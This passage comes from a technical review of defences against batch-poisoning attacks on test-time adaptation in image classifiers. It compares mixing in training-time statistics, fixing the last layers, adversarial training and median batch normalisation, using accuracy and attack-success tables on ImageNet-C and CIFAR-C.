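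Mixing also lowers the variance. Under the strong attack the batch variance is 16.8, so the mixed variance at $\tau = 0.6$ is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 16.8 = 7.32$, and the layer divides by 2.71 instead of 4.10. Because the divisor shrinks along with the offset, the average benign output is 0.52, slightly more than the 0.49 under TeBN. Mixing does help benign activations on this channel keep more of their spread, with a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.24. Averaging standard deviations instead of variances, as You and colleagues did, would raise this to about 0.45. Whether a shifted average or a reduced spread does more harm in a later layer depends on that layer's weights, so a calculation for one channel can't predict how many labels an attack will change.

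Wu and colleagues base their own theoretical argument on the gradient that the attacker uses to search for malicious pictures. This gradient measures how much a small change in a malicious activation changes the victim's output, and for a single layer it contains the factor $(1-\tau)/n$. They conclude that the gradient shrinks as $\tau$ rises and reaches zero at $\tau = 1$, provided that the batch statistics are close to the training-time statistics. A strong corruption or a successful attack breaks that condition. In the hypothetical channel, the divisor $\bar{\sigma}$ also shrinks as $\tau$ rises, which offsets part of the protection. The effect of the batch mean on a normalised output is proportional to $(1-\tau)/\bar{\sigma}$, so at $\tau = 0.6$ it falls by about 39% rather than 60%.

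The results for indiscriminate attacks indicate roughly when an attack outweighs the natural shift in a real network. When five of 200 inputs were malicious, TeBN still made fewer errors on ImageNet-C than the unadapted network, but with ten it made more. Full adaptation can therefore be better for the average user than no adaptation when an attacker controls only a few inputs, although an intermediate weight might be better than either.

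### Accuracy at different mixing weights

Wu and colleagues measured corruption accuracy without malicious inputs over a grid of settings, with eleven mixing weights for each benchmark. The table covers most of these weights for networks with ordinary training. The ImageNet-C results come from the 50-layer network used in the attack experiments, and the CIFAR results come from a wide residual network.

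| Mixing weight $\tau$ | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.18% | 86.50% | 68.80% |
| 0.2 | 52.52% | 86.53% | 68.92% |
| 0.4 | 52.83% | 86.65% | 68.98% |
| 0.6 | 53.27% | 86.53% | 68.65% |
| 0.7 | 53.23% | 86.06% | 67.98% |
| 0.8 | 52.23% | 84.86% | 66.49% |
| 0.9 | 49.20% | 82.01% | 63.47% |
| 1 | 39.83% | 74.92% | 56.44% |

Giving the training-time statistics a weight of up to about 0.6 does not reduce average accuracy. Accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points on ImageNet-C and changes by less than 0.2 points on the CIFAR benchmarks. An operator who uses TeBN could therefore give these statistics more than half the weight and lose almost no accuracy, even if no attack occurs.

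Accuracy falls at higher weights, and the decline starts at a lower weight on the CIFAR benchmarks than on ImageNet-C. A weight of 0.8 matches TeBN's accuracy on ImageNet-C but loses 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.3 on CIFAR-100-C. A weight of 0.9 loses between 3 and 5.3 points. The steepest drop is from 0.9 to 1, where accuracy falls by another 7 to 9 points. On networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the decline on ImageNet-C begins at lower weights.

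According to the calculation for the mean, a single layer corrects only a tenth of the natural shift at a weight of 0.9, yet the ImageNet-C network keeps about three quarters of the accuracy that TeBN adds. This is likely because small corrections add up across the network's 53 normalisation layers. The effects of an attack can add up in the same way, so a weight of 0.9 doesn't necessarily remove nine tenths of an attacker's influence.

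It is also unclear why moderate mixing helps with batches as large as 200. In the formula of Schneider and colleagues, a weight of 0.6 at this batch size corresponds to an $N$ of 300. If random error in the mean were the only reason to mix, that value would be best for a natural shift of about 0.06 standard deviations, which seems small for pictures with visible corruption. The mismatch that You and colleagues describe may partly explain the benefit, and so may the selection of classes in each batch. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a batch of 200 pictures must leave out at least 800, and its statistics partly reflect which classes are present. That would fit the larger gain on ImageNet-C, although the networks and picture sizes also differ.

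These figures are averages over 15 corruption types at severity 3, which limits what an operator can infer from them. A more severe corruption usually causes a larger natural shift, and the uncorrected part $\tau\delta$ grows with it, so a weight that doesn't lower accuracy at severity 3 may well lower it at severity 5. The amount of mixing that is possible without losing accuracy probably also differs between brightness changes and heavy noise, and a gain on one corruption type can offset a loss on another in the average.

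Batch statistics sometimes improve accuracy very little, or even reduce it. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch contained many corruption types and severities, batch statistics lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. In their test of a very large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, batch statistics raised the mean corruption error from 45.7% to 47.3%. For that network, using only the training-time statistics (a weight of 1) would be more accurate than TeBN and immune to attacks through the batch statistics.

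### Attack success rates with mixing

Raising the mixing weight generally made the targeted attack less successful, and Wu and colleagues chose 0.6 as the highest weight that did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. The amount of protection depends on the benchmark and the number of malicious inputs.

On the CIFAR benchmarks, the defence was tested with 40 malicious inputs out of 200. Against the same type of network without a defence, the attack on TeBN succeeded in 93.7% of trials on CIFAR-10-C and 97.5% on CIFAR-100-C. A weight of 0.6 lowered the success rate by about 30 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of the attacks still worked.

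On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious inputs are enough for the attack on TeBN to succeed in every trial. Mixing alone seems to have lowered this rate by only about 10 points for the network with ordinary training. That estimate is the difference between two rounded results. Mixing and a further measure in the last layers, described below, together lowered the rate by about 50 points, and the last-layer measure accounted for about 40 of them. The success rate of about 20% that Wu and colleagues highlight for a weight of 0.6 applies to adversarially trained networks, which are harder to attack even without mixing.

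The calculation for the mean helps to explain why the gain on ImageNet-C is so small. At a weight of 0.6, 40% of the attacker's displacement remains. If the displacement is proportional to the number of malicious inputs, 20 of them have about the same effect as 8 would have without mixing. Against undefended TeBN, 5 malicious inputs succeeded in 80.8% of trials and 10 in 99.5%, so one would expect 8 to succeed in around 90%. The same reasoning gives a plausible figure for CIFAR-100-C, where 40 malicious inputs would act like 16, and 20 succeeded in 64.8% of trials on the undefended wide residual network.

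By this estimate, a mixing weight of 0.6 raises the number of inputs the attacker needs by a factor of about 2.5. This is a serious obstacle if the service limits how many inputs each user can submit, or if the attacker already needed a large share of the batch. It matters less on ImageNet-C, where an attacker who needed 10 inputs out of 200 would now need 25. A weight of 0.8 would raise the factor to 5 and, according to the accuracy grid, would not lower accuracy on ImageNet-C compared with TeBN. However, the estimate ignores the variance and the interaction between layers, so that weight would still need to be tested.

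The experiments are limited in scope in two ways. The success rates are for targeted attacks, so they don't show how far mixing would limit the rise in overall error rate under an indiscriminate attack. Wu and colleagues also ran most of their defence experiments on TeBN, because their usual attack does not account for parameter updates and could make a method such as TENT look safer than it is. Mixing does not stop malicious inputs from contributing to the updates of the scales and offsets. Park and colleagues later tested the defence independently and found that it gave limited protection.

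### Training-time statistics in the last layers

The mixing formula uses the same weight throughout the network, but the attack mainly changes the batch statistics of the last few layers. Wu and colleagues measured this by making separate histograms of the channel means and variances in each normalisation layer. They compared the histograms with and without the attack using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values have to move to turn one histogram into the other. They divided this distance by the range of the values without an attack to make layers comparable.

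They set the weight to 1 in the last layers, because the distance was largest there, and kept it at 0.6 in the others. A layer with a weight of 1 uses only training-time statistics and processes each picture independently, so malicious inputs can't influence other users' pictures in that layer. But the victim's activations have already passed through the earlier layers, where the attacker still has some influence.

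The histogram evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A histogram pools all the channels of a layer, so it would look unchanged if some channels rose while others fell by a similar amount, even though the shift would affect later layers. The large change in the last layers may also be an accumulation of small changes in earlier ones. If so, fixing the last layers removes the most visible damage but leaves part of its cause. An attacker who can no longer use the last layers can also search for images that do more damage in the earlier ones.

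The last layers also matter for ordinary adaptation. Schneider and colleagues compared training-time statistics with the true statistics of each ImageNet-C corruption in a network of the same depth, and found that the natural shift is concentrated in the first and last layers. They suggest that the first layers respond to superficial changes such as brightness and contrast, while the last layers respond to changes that affect image content. Keeping training-time statistics in the last layers therefore gives up correction where the natural shift is among the largest.

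The accuracy grid shows how much this costs on ImageNet-C. Each column uses a different mixing weight in the layers that still adapt.

| Last layers fixed to training-time statistics | $\tau = 0$ elsewhere | $\tau = 0.6$ elsewhere | $\tau = 0.8$ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.18% | 53.27% | 52.23% |
| 8 | 51.97% | 52.50% | 50.41% |
| 16 | 51.80% | 51.15% | 48.61% |
| 32 | 48.06% | 46.23% | 44.46% |

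With a weight of 0.6 in the other layers, fixing 8 layers lowers accuracy by 0.8 points and leaves the network slightly more accurate than TeBN. Fixing 16 lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, and fixing 32 lowers it by 7 points, which removes about half of the accuracy that TeBN adds to the unadapted network.

Mixing in training-time statistics and fixing layers together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Fixing 16 layers lowers accuracy by 0.4 points if the remaining layers use only batch statistics, by 2.1 points at a mixing weight of 0.6 and by 3.6 points at 0.8. A natural explanation is that TeBN removes most of the shift in the early layers, so the last layers receive nearly normal activations and have little left to correct. With mixing, the early layers let more of the shift through, and the fixed layers at the end can't correct it. An operator has to test the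 two measures together, because adding the losses from separate tests would underestimate the combined loss.

Sixteen layers are a much larger part of the network on the CIFAR benchmarks, where the wide residual network has only 25 normalisation layers. At a weight of 0.6, fixing the last 4 layers reduces accuracy by about 0.3 points on both benchmarks. Fixing 16 reduces it from 86.53% to 82.16% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.65% to 63.80% on CIFAR-100-C. Wu and colleagues report that fixed layers lower the attack success rate on these benchmarks by a further 15 points without a loss of accuracy. The grid supports the claim about accuracy for a few fixed layers, but not for 16.

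Fixing layers protects better than mixing on ImageNet-C. With 20 malicious inputs, fixing 8 layers lowered the attack success rate by about 40 points. The best combination of both measures lowered it by about 50 points, from 100% to roughly 50%. This is a good result for a defence that loses little or no accuracy compared with TeBN, needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time.

But doubling the number of malicious inputs undoes most of this protection. With 40 malicious inputs, a weight of 0.6 and 16 fixed layers lowered the success rate by only about 20 percentage points, so around four in five attacks still succeeded. Accuracy at these settings is 51.15%, about one point below TeBN. Stronger settings would presumably stop more attacks, but accuracy in the grid declines quickly from there. With 32 fixed layers or a weight of 0.9, the network loses several points of accuracy for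 protection that may never be needed.

The experiments don't show whether an operator needs both measures. Wu and colleagues tested fixed layers against the attack only in combination with a weight of 0.6. According to the grid, fixing 16 layers and using TeBN in the others would give 51.80% accuracy, compared with 51.15% for the combination. If most of the protection comes from the fixed layers, this simpler version might be nearly as safe. But the attacker would then have full influence over the batch statistics of the first 37 layers.

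### Settings for an unknown corruption

The mixing weight of 0.6 and the choice of 8 or 16 fixed layers come from experiments in which the researchers had the corrupted pictures and their correct labels, so they could see where accuracy began to fall and stop just before that point. An operator who deploys a network doesn't know which corruption will arrive or how severe it will be, and has no labels to check accuracy against. This matters because, by the calculation for the mean, the best weight depends on the size of the natural shift and on how far an attacker can displace the batch mean, and both are unknown in advance.

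The weight of 0.9 that You and colleagues found best for changes of style would lower accuracy by 3 points on ImageNet-C and 4.5 points on CIFAR-10-C compared with TeBN. Schneider and colleagues chose their values of $N$ on the four extra corruption types that the benchmark provides for tuning, which works if the corruption at test time resembles those four. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method trades accuracy for robustness and doesn't remove the vulnerability. They also say that choosing both settings without information about the shift is a challenging problem that they have not solved.

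## Starting from an adversarially trained model

Mixing limits how far a batch can move the statistics. Wu and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the statistics alone and changes the network that adapts, by starting from one that has undergone adversarial training. In this form of training, the developer searches for the small change to each training picture that raises the network's loss the most, and then trains the network to label the changed picture correctly. The objective is

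$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with label $y$, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum allowed size of that change.

Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against ordinary adversarial examples. An attack on test-time adaptation leaves the victim's picture unchanged, so the protection may not carry over. Wu and colleagues expected it to, because the altered pictures used in training also shift the batch statistics, which should teach the network to cope with such shifts. Another possible reason is that adversarial training makes activations less sensitive to pixel changes, so each malicious picture moves the statistics less. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

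### Attack success rates

Wu and colleagues ran the targeted Distribution Invading Attack against two 50-layer networks that groups led by Salman and Engstrom had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Both networks adapted with TeBN. When 8 of 200 inputs were malicious, the attack success rate on ImageNet-C was about 80 percentage points lower than for a network with ordinary training. Judging by the ordinary network's results with 5 and 10 malicious inputs, roughly 10% to 20% of attacks on the robust networks must still have succeeded.

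With 32 malicious inputs, the success rate was again above 70%. Against the ordinary network, 5 inputs are enough for a similar rate. Adversarial training therefore multiplies the number of inputs an attacker needs by about six, compared with an estimated 2.5 for a mixing weight of 0.6. It also lowered the success rate of 32 malicious inputs by about 60 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and 70 points on CIFAR-100-C, but attacks with more inputs still succeeded.

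Adversarial training prepares a network only for small changes to an image, while the malicious images in these tests could contain any valid pixel values. The protection extends well beyond the training conditions, but it is not guaranteed to hold against a different attack.

### Accuracy without an attack

The effect on corruption accuracy depends on the dataset. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results at severity 3 for several values of the mixing weight τ. It labels each adversarially trained network by the researcher whose group trained it. One of these researchers, Dongxian Wu, was not involved in the attack paper.

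| Benchmark | Network | τ = 0 (TeBN) | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary training | 52.18% | 53.27% | 52.23% | 39.83% |
| | Salman | 53.50% | 52.89% | 49.61% | 30.66% |
| | Engstrom | 53.14% | 52.52% | 48.80% | 31.02% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary training | 86.50% | 86.53% | 84.86% | 74.92% |
| | Gowal | 84.86% | 85.38% | 84.38% | 79.54% |
| | D. Wu | 83.22% | 84.72% | 83.97% | 79.10% |
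| CIFAR-100-C | Ordinary training | 68.80% | 68.65% | 66.49% | 56.44% |
| | Pang | 57.10% | 59.11% | 57.98% | 52.52% |
| | Rebuffi | 54.30% | 57.83% | 56.36% | 50.59% |

With TeBN, the robust networks are about one point more accurate than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C, but 2 to 3 points less accurate on CIFAR-10-C and 12 to 15 points less accurate on CIFAR-100-C. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss on CIFAR-100-C, where the error with TeBN was 31.3% for an ordinary network and 42.0% for an adversarially trained one.

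Wu and colleagues write that robust networks with adaptation do better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C. Their own figures for TeBN contradict this, but it may hold for methods that also update the network's parameters. With TENT, one such method, Rifat and colleagues measured an error of 16.2% for the robust network and 17.0% for the ordinary one. Parameter updates also help robust networks on uncorrupted images. Dongxian Wu's network labelled 88.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly without adaptation, 86.4% with TeBN and 92.8% with TENT. But most of the attack tests on robust networks used TeBN, so there is less evidence about how well these networks resist attack with the methods that make them most accurate.

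*Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) also found that robust networks do well on ImageNet-C. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary 50-layer network and a robust one, averaged over all five severities. Other researchers, building on the Engstrom group's work, had trained the robust network against changes of up to 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

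| Corruption | Ordinary, training-time statistics | Ordinary, batch statistics | Robust, training-time statistics | Robust, batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.4% | 62.8% | 60.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.5% | 42.0% | 24.0% | 55.5% |
| Defocus blur | 39.1% | 36.3% | 23.9% | 45.2% |
| Fog | 44.1% | 58.3% | 6.9% | 45.2% |
| Contrast | 38.8% | 50.9% | 9.1% | 43.0% |
| Brightness | 66.5% | 69.8% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
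| Average of all 15 types | 39.0% | 49.0% | 32.2% | 51.7% |

With batch statistics, the robust network is more accurate than the ordinary one on 10 of the 15 corruption types, including every kind of noise and blur. It is less accurate on fog, contrast, brightness, pixelation and elastic distortion, and almost 14 points less accurate on uncorrupted pictures. Although the two networks have similar averages, an operator who expects mostly clean or slightly brightened pictures would lose a lot of accuracy by using this defence. Under heavy corruption (severity 5), Wu and colleagues found the robust networks about 10 points more accurate than the ordinary network when both adapted.

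On CIFAR-100-C, the accuracy lost through adversarial training can exceed the damage from the attack. Rifat and colleagues tested their own indiscriminate attack, which alters 40 of 200 pictures almost invisibly and doesn't use the correct labels, on two networks with the same architecture. One was adversarially trained, and the other was trained with AugMix, which blends randomly distorted versions of each training picture. Both adapted with TeBN. The table gives their error rates.

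| Training | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.4% | 24.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.2% | 21.4% | 42.0% | 43.0% |

The attack adds only 1 to 2 points to the robust network's error, so on CIFAR-10-C the robust network is the better choice under attack. On CIFAR-100-C, however, the AugMix network makes fewer errors under attack than the robust network makes without one. The comparison could differ against an attacker who doesn't need to hide the changes. Wu and colleagues' unrestricted attack on an ordinary network raised TeBN's error on CIFAR-100-C by 24 points, compared with 7 points here.

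The robust network was also weaker against a kind of change it had not trained on. Its training limited the change to each pixel separately. When Rifat and colleagues instead limited the combined size of the changes across the image, the attack raised the network's error to 23.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.4% on CIFAR-100-C.

### Combining adversarial training with mixing

Falling back on training-time statistics to defend against a suspected attack lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C far more for a robust network than for an ordinary one. Moving from TeBN to τ = 1 lowers the Salman network's accuracy by 22.8 points, to 30.66%, and the ordinary network's by 12.4 points. At τ = 0.8, the ordinary network is no less accurate than with TeBN, but the robust networks lose about 4 points.

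In Nandy and colleagues' tests, the robust network without adaptation is almost useless on fog and reduced contrast, and these two corruptions account for nearly two thirds of its average deficit against the ordinary network. Reduced contrast makes pixels more alike, which also shrinks the spread of activations in the first layers. Using batch statistics largely undoes this, because the layer then divides by the smaller spread. It is less clear why robust networks suffer so much more than ordinary ones when the change is left uncorrected.

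On CIFAR, the pattern is reversed. Moving to τ = 1 lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by about 12 points on each benchmark, but the robust networks' accuracy by only 4 to 5. The greater dependence on the batch is therefore specific to these ImageNet networks, not a general property of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100-C, moderate mixing at a weight of 0.6 even raises the robust networks' accuracy, by 2.0 points for Pang's and 3.5 for Rebuffi's.

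Batch statistics also help the Salman network mainly in its early layers. When the first 21 of its 53 normalisation layers use only batch statistics and the last 32 use training-time statistics, its accuracy is 51.71%, which preserves 92% of the gain from full TeBN. The ordinary network keeps only 67% of its gain under the same arrangement (48.06% accuracy). Since the attack disturbs the last layers most, using training-time statistics in many of them looks like a natural addition to adversarial training, though Wu and colleagues didn't test how well this protects the network without mixing.

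The combined defence works much better on robust networks. With 20 malicious inputs on ImageNet-C, a mixing weight of 0.6 brings the attack success rate down to about 20%. The previous section estimated that 20 malicious inputs at this weight have about the same effect as 8 without mixing. The result agrees with that estimate, since 8 inputs rarely succeed against a robust network but usually do against an ordinary one.

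The difference is larger with 40 malicious inputs. A mixing weight of 0.6 and 16 fixed layers lower the attack success rate by about 70 percentage points on the robust networks, compared with about 20 on the ordinary one, so at most about 30% of attacks on the robust networks still succeed. With these settings, the Salman network's accuracy on corrupted data is 51.97%, almost the same as an ordinary network's with TeBN and no defence. This is the best balance between accuracy and robustness in Wu and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiments, although the Salman network is still less accurate on uncorrupted pictures.

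That balance applies to an average over corruptions at medium severity. Nandy and colleagues tested mixing on robust networks under very heavy Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of half the pixel range. The network from the table above was 44.8% accurate with batch statistics alone. Its accuracy fell to 43.5% at a weight of 0.3, 41.1% at 0.5 and 20.6% at 0.7. On the ImageNet-C average, a weight of 0.7 lowers the Salman network's accuracy by only 1.5 points. An operator who chooses the weight based on the average could therefore lose more than half of the network's accuracy under heavy noise.

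### Whether an operator can obtain a robust network

Rifat and colleagues list adversarial training among the defences that are either ineffective or "violate key assumptions" of test-time adaptation. They don't name the assumptions, but adaptation methods are meant to work on whatever trained network the operator already has. Koziak and Guo (2026) write in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* that many such defences need labelled training data or retraining, neither of which is available when a network adapts only from incoming images.

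The operator doesn't have to do the training, though. Wu and colleagues downloaded their robust networks from RobustBench, a public collection, and so did Rifat and colleagues. This works for ImageNet and CIFAR, but it helps much less in a factory that sorts its own parts or a hospital that classifies its own scans. Someone would have to train a robust network for those classes, with labelled pictures and a search for the most harmful change at every training step.

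The accuracy loss may also be larger on such specialised data. Koziak and Guo compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, both without adaptation, on PACS, where the test pictures are in a new style. Without an attack, accuracy averaged over the four styles was 80.1% for the ordinary network and 58.1% for the adversarially trained one. On Office-Home, the figures were 62.6% and 38.0%. When they replaced every PACS test picture with an adversarial example prepared on another network, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.6%, and the adversarially trained network's only to 57.8%.

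This attack alters the images being classified, so it doesn't measure protection against malicious images elsewhere in the batch. Accuracy without an attack is still a concern, because the 22-point gap on PACS is far larger than the 9-point gap between the unadapted Salman network and the ordinary one on ImageNet-C. Batch statistics closed that smaller gap completely. Koziak and Guo did not let their robust network adapt, so it isn't known how much of the larger gap batch statistics would close.

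## Replacing the batch mean with the median

Park and colleagues proposed median batch normalisation (MedBN), in which each normalisation layer centres its activations on the median of the batch instead of the mean. The median is the middle value when the activations are sorted, so a few extreme values barely move it. MedBN works on trained networks that already have batch normalisation layers, and it has no setting to tune. It needs neither the suitable robust network that adversarial training requires nor a mixing weight, which would have to suit a corruption nobody has seen yet.

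### The formulas and the theorem

For each channel $c$, MedBN computes

$$\eta_c = \operatorname{median}_{n,h,w}\,(z_{nhw}), \qquad \rho_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(z_{nhw}-\eta_c\right)^2$$

The layer then uses $\eta_c$ and $\rho_c^2$ in place of the batch mean and variance. Everything else stays the same, so methods such as TENT can run on top of it. Only $\eta_c$ is a median, since $\rho_c^2$ is still an average of distances from that median.

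Park and colleagues justify the change with a theorem about $n$ numbers, of which an attacker controls $m$. By its first part, even one malicious number can move the mean by any amount. In the proof, the attacker sets every malicious number to the benign mean plus $L$. The overall mean then differs from the benign mean by $mL/n$, and the attacker can make $L$ as large as they like.

The second part states that the median can move only a limited distance as long as fewer than half of the numbers are malicious. The overall median can't lie above every benign number, because more than half of all the numbers would then be below it. For the same reason, it can't lie below all of them. It therefore lies within the benign range, as do the benign median and the benign mean, so it differs from either by at most the distance between the smallest and largest benign numbers.

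The theorem overstates the danger of the mean, because a normalisation layer also divides by the spread, which limits how far extreme activations can shift the benign outputs. The theorem also treats the benign activations as fixed. In a deep network, the attack has already changed them by the time they reach the later layers, so limiting the shift in one layer doesn't limit the number of wrong labels.

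### The effect on the centre and the spread

In the hypothetical channel from the earlier sections, 40 malicious activations of −9 moved the batch mean from 1 to −1. They move the median only from 1 to about 0.68, because the 37.5% of benign activations below that point and the malicious 20% of the batch together make up half of all activations. If the next step passes on only positive values, it passes 62.5% of the benign activations with the median, compared with 98% under TeBN and 84% without adaptation.

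MedBN corrects most of the shift in this channel, reducing the average benign output from 0.49 to 0.07, but it does not restore the lost spread. The standard deviation of the benign outputs is 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 under TeBN. This is because MedBN averages squared distances from the median, and the average squared distance from any point equals the variance plus the squared distance between that point and the mean. Here that gives $16.8 + 1.68^2$, or about 19.6, so MedBN divides by 4.43, while TeBN divides by 4.10.

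An attacker who knows about the median would choose less extreme values. Any malicious value below 0.68 moves the median by the same amount, and values just below 0.68 don't inflate the spread. Such values raise the average benign output to 0.34. The table shows the largest average output an attacker can cause in this channel for different malicious shares of the batch.

| Malicious share of the batch | Largest shift of the median | Largest average benign output, MedBN | Largest average benign output, TeBN |
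|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The median's advantage over the mean shrinks as the attacker controls more of the batch, and by 40% the median is the worse choice in this channel. The calculation assumes that the attacker can set activations freely, which is harder in a real network because the same pixels determine thousands of activations.

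MedBN does better in measurements on a real network than in the hypothetical channel. Park and colleagues compared the statistics of attacked batches with those of the benign inputs alone. In the deeper layers, the attack changed both the centre and the spread less under MedBN than under ordinary batch normalisation. MedBN's formula for the spread can't explain the smaller change in spread, because $\rho_c^2$ is never smaller than the variance of the same activations. The most likely explanation is that the activations themselves were less extreme under MedBN. Malicious inputs in those layers lay close to the benign ones under MedBN, whereas they become outliers under ordinary batch normalisation.

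That difference may arise because smaller disturbances in the early layers leave less for later layers to amplify. Or the attacker, who optimised the malicious inputs against MedBN, may have failed to find inputs with extreme activations.

### Accuracy without an attack

A network learns its weights with activations centred on their mean. The median equals the mean when the activations are symmetrically distributed, but not when they are skewed. For example, a channel that responds to a rare pattern may have mostly low activations and a few very high ones. If its activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean and variance of 1, their median is 0.69. MedBN then gives an average output of 0.29 instead of 0 even without an attack, which is almost as large as the 0.34 that an attacker with 20% of the batch can cause in the hypothetical channel.

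The median is also a slightly less precise estimate than the mean, with a standard error about 25% larger for normally distributed activations. This matters little in large batches, so skewness more plausibly explains most of the lost accuracy.

Park and colleagues also tested a fully median-based variant, which measures spread by the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances $|z-\eta_c|$. In the hypothetical channel, the attack raises this measure only from 0.67 to 0.93. The table compares the variant with MedBN and ordinary batch statistics, all using TeBN for adaptation at corruption severity 5. One-off attacks used 40 malicious inputs out of 200 on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C.

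| Benchmark | Batch statistics | Error without an attack | Targeted attack success rate | Error under indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | 14.92% | 83.91% | 31.02% |
| | MedBN | 15.19% | 19.16% | 22.34% |
| | Fully median-based | 18.40% | 2.93% | 23.46% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Ordinary | 40.08% | 91.78% | 59.80% |
| | MedBN | 40.77% | 2.80% | 48.55% |
| | Fully median-based | 46.13% | 0.13% | 53.41% |
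| ImageNet-C | Ordinary | 66.62% | 97.78% | 81.46% |
| | MedBN | 69.55% | 0.36% | 69.74% |
| | Fully median-based | 85.08% | 0.27% | 84.99% |

MedBN stops nearly all targeted attacks on ImageNet-C, but it lowers accuracy by about 3 points when there is no attack. On the CIFAR benchmarks, the drop is less than 1 point. Indiscriminate attacks barely raise MedBN's error on ImageNet-C but raise it by 7 to 8 points on the CIFAR benchmarks. The malicious share of each batch was twice as high on CIFAR, which may explain part of the difference.

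The fully median-based variant stops more targeted attacks than MedBN does, but it has a higher error in every other column. On ImageNet-C, it makes more mistakes without an attack than ordinary TeBN makes under one. Part of this loss may come from scaling. For normally distributed activations, the median absolute deviation is about 0.67 standard deviations, so dividing by it makes the outputs about 48% too large. The paper's formula doesn't correct for this. A corrected version might lose less accuracy, though skewed activations would still cause errors.

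### Comparison across seven adaptation methods

Park and colleagues combined MedBN with seven adaptation methods. The seven included TeBN, TENT and three methods that build on entropy minimisation. ETA leaves uncertain predictions out of the parameter update. SAR does the same and also looks for parameter values at which small changes have little effect. SoTTA adapts only to inputs with confident predictions and averages its batch statistics over time.

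The other two methods change only the statistics. The first uses a moving average that starts from the training-time statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%. The second is Wu and colleagues' mixing defence, including their special treatment of the last layers. The table shows how the results on ImageNet-C change when MedBN replaces ordinary batch statistics in each method.

| Method | Error without an attack | Targeted attack success rate | Error under indiscriminate attack |
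|---|---|---|---|
| TeBN | 66.62% → 69.55% | 97.78% → 0.36% | 81.46% → 69.74% |
| TENT | 61.08% → 68.38% | 91.47% → 0.44% | 72.82% → 68.01% |
| ETA | 59.13% → 66.20% | 94.49% → 0.44% | 74.15% → 68.47% |
| SAR | 62.13% → 66.65% | 64.53% → 0.44% | 77.74% → 69.54% |
| SoTTA | 60.87% → 64.39% | 15.29% → 0.80% | 66.05% → 64.22% |
| Moving average | 68.35% → 70.18% | 11.02% → 0.27% | 73.21% → 70.22% |
| Mixing | 66.62% → 68.27% | 32.18% → 1.07% | 77.28% → 69.24% |

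MedBN's effect on TeBN's error is a poor predictor of its effect on other methods. It raises the error of TENT and ETA by about 7 points, more than twice the increase for TeBN. TENT's error on this benchmark is normally 5.5 points lower than TeBN's, but only 1.2 points lower when both use MedBN.

Mixing and the moving average stop most targeted attacks without a median. They do less against indiscriminate attacks, where mixing lowers TeBN's error by only about 4 points, but mixing adds no error when there is no attack. SoTTA with ordinary statistics has lower error under an indiscriminate attack than TeBN with MedBN has without one. An operator who cares mainly about average error may therefore gain more from a better adaptation method than from adding a median to TeBN. However, about 15% of targeted attacks on SoTTA still succeed.

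The reported success rate of the targeted attack on SAR with ordinary statistics is probably too low. It is exactly 66.67% for 8 of the 15 corruption types, which suggests that one of three runs failed. Under a sustained attack, the rate was 96.89%.

On CIFAR-10-C, MedBN costs less accuracy but also gives weaker protection:

| Method | Error without an attack | Targeted attack success rate | Error under indiscriminate attack |
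|---|---|---|---|
| TeBN | 14.92% → 15.19% | 83.91% → 19.16% | 31.02% → 22.34% |
| TENT | 13.68% → 14.12% | 72.36% → 18.36% | 28.13% → 20.30% |
| ETA | 13.14% → 13.67% | 75.07% → 18.00% | 27.42% → 19.81% |
| SAR | 13.28% → 13.35% | 77.42% → 18.04% | 27.56% → 19.60% |
| SoTTA | 13.73% → 14.06% | 21.47% → 7.82% | 20.40% → 16.49% |
| Moving average | 14.87% → 15.14% | 18.18% → 8.67% | 21.65% → 17.77% |
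| Mixing | 15.31% → 15.20% | 33.91% → 8.76% | 27.96% → 19.06% |

About 19% of targeted attacks succeed against MedBN alone, but adding mixing or a moving average reduces this to less than 9%. On CIFAR-100-C, MedBN keeps the targeted success rate below 5% with all seven methods and raises error by at most 2.2 points when there is no attack.

### Sustained attacks, larger attacks and other networks

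Sustained targeted attacks gave results close to those of one-off attacks. For TeBN with MedBN, the attack success rate was 19.20% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.27% on ImageNet-C.

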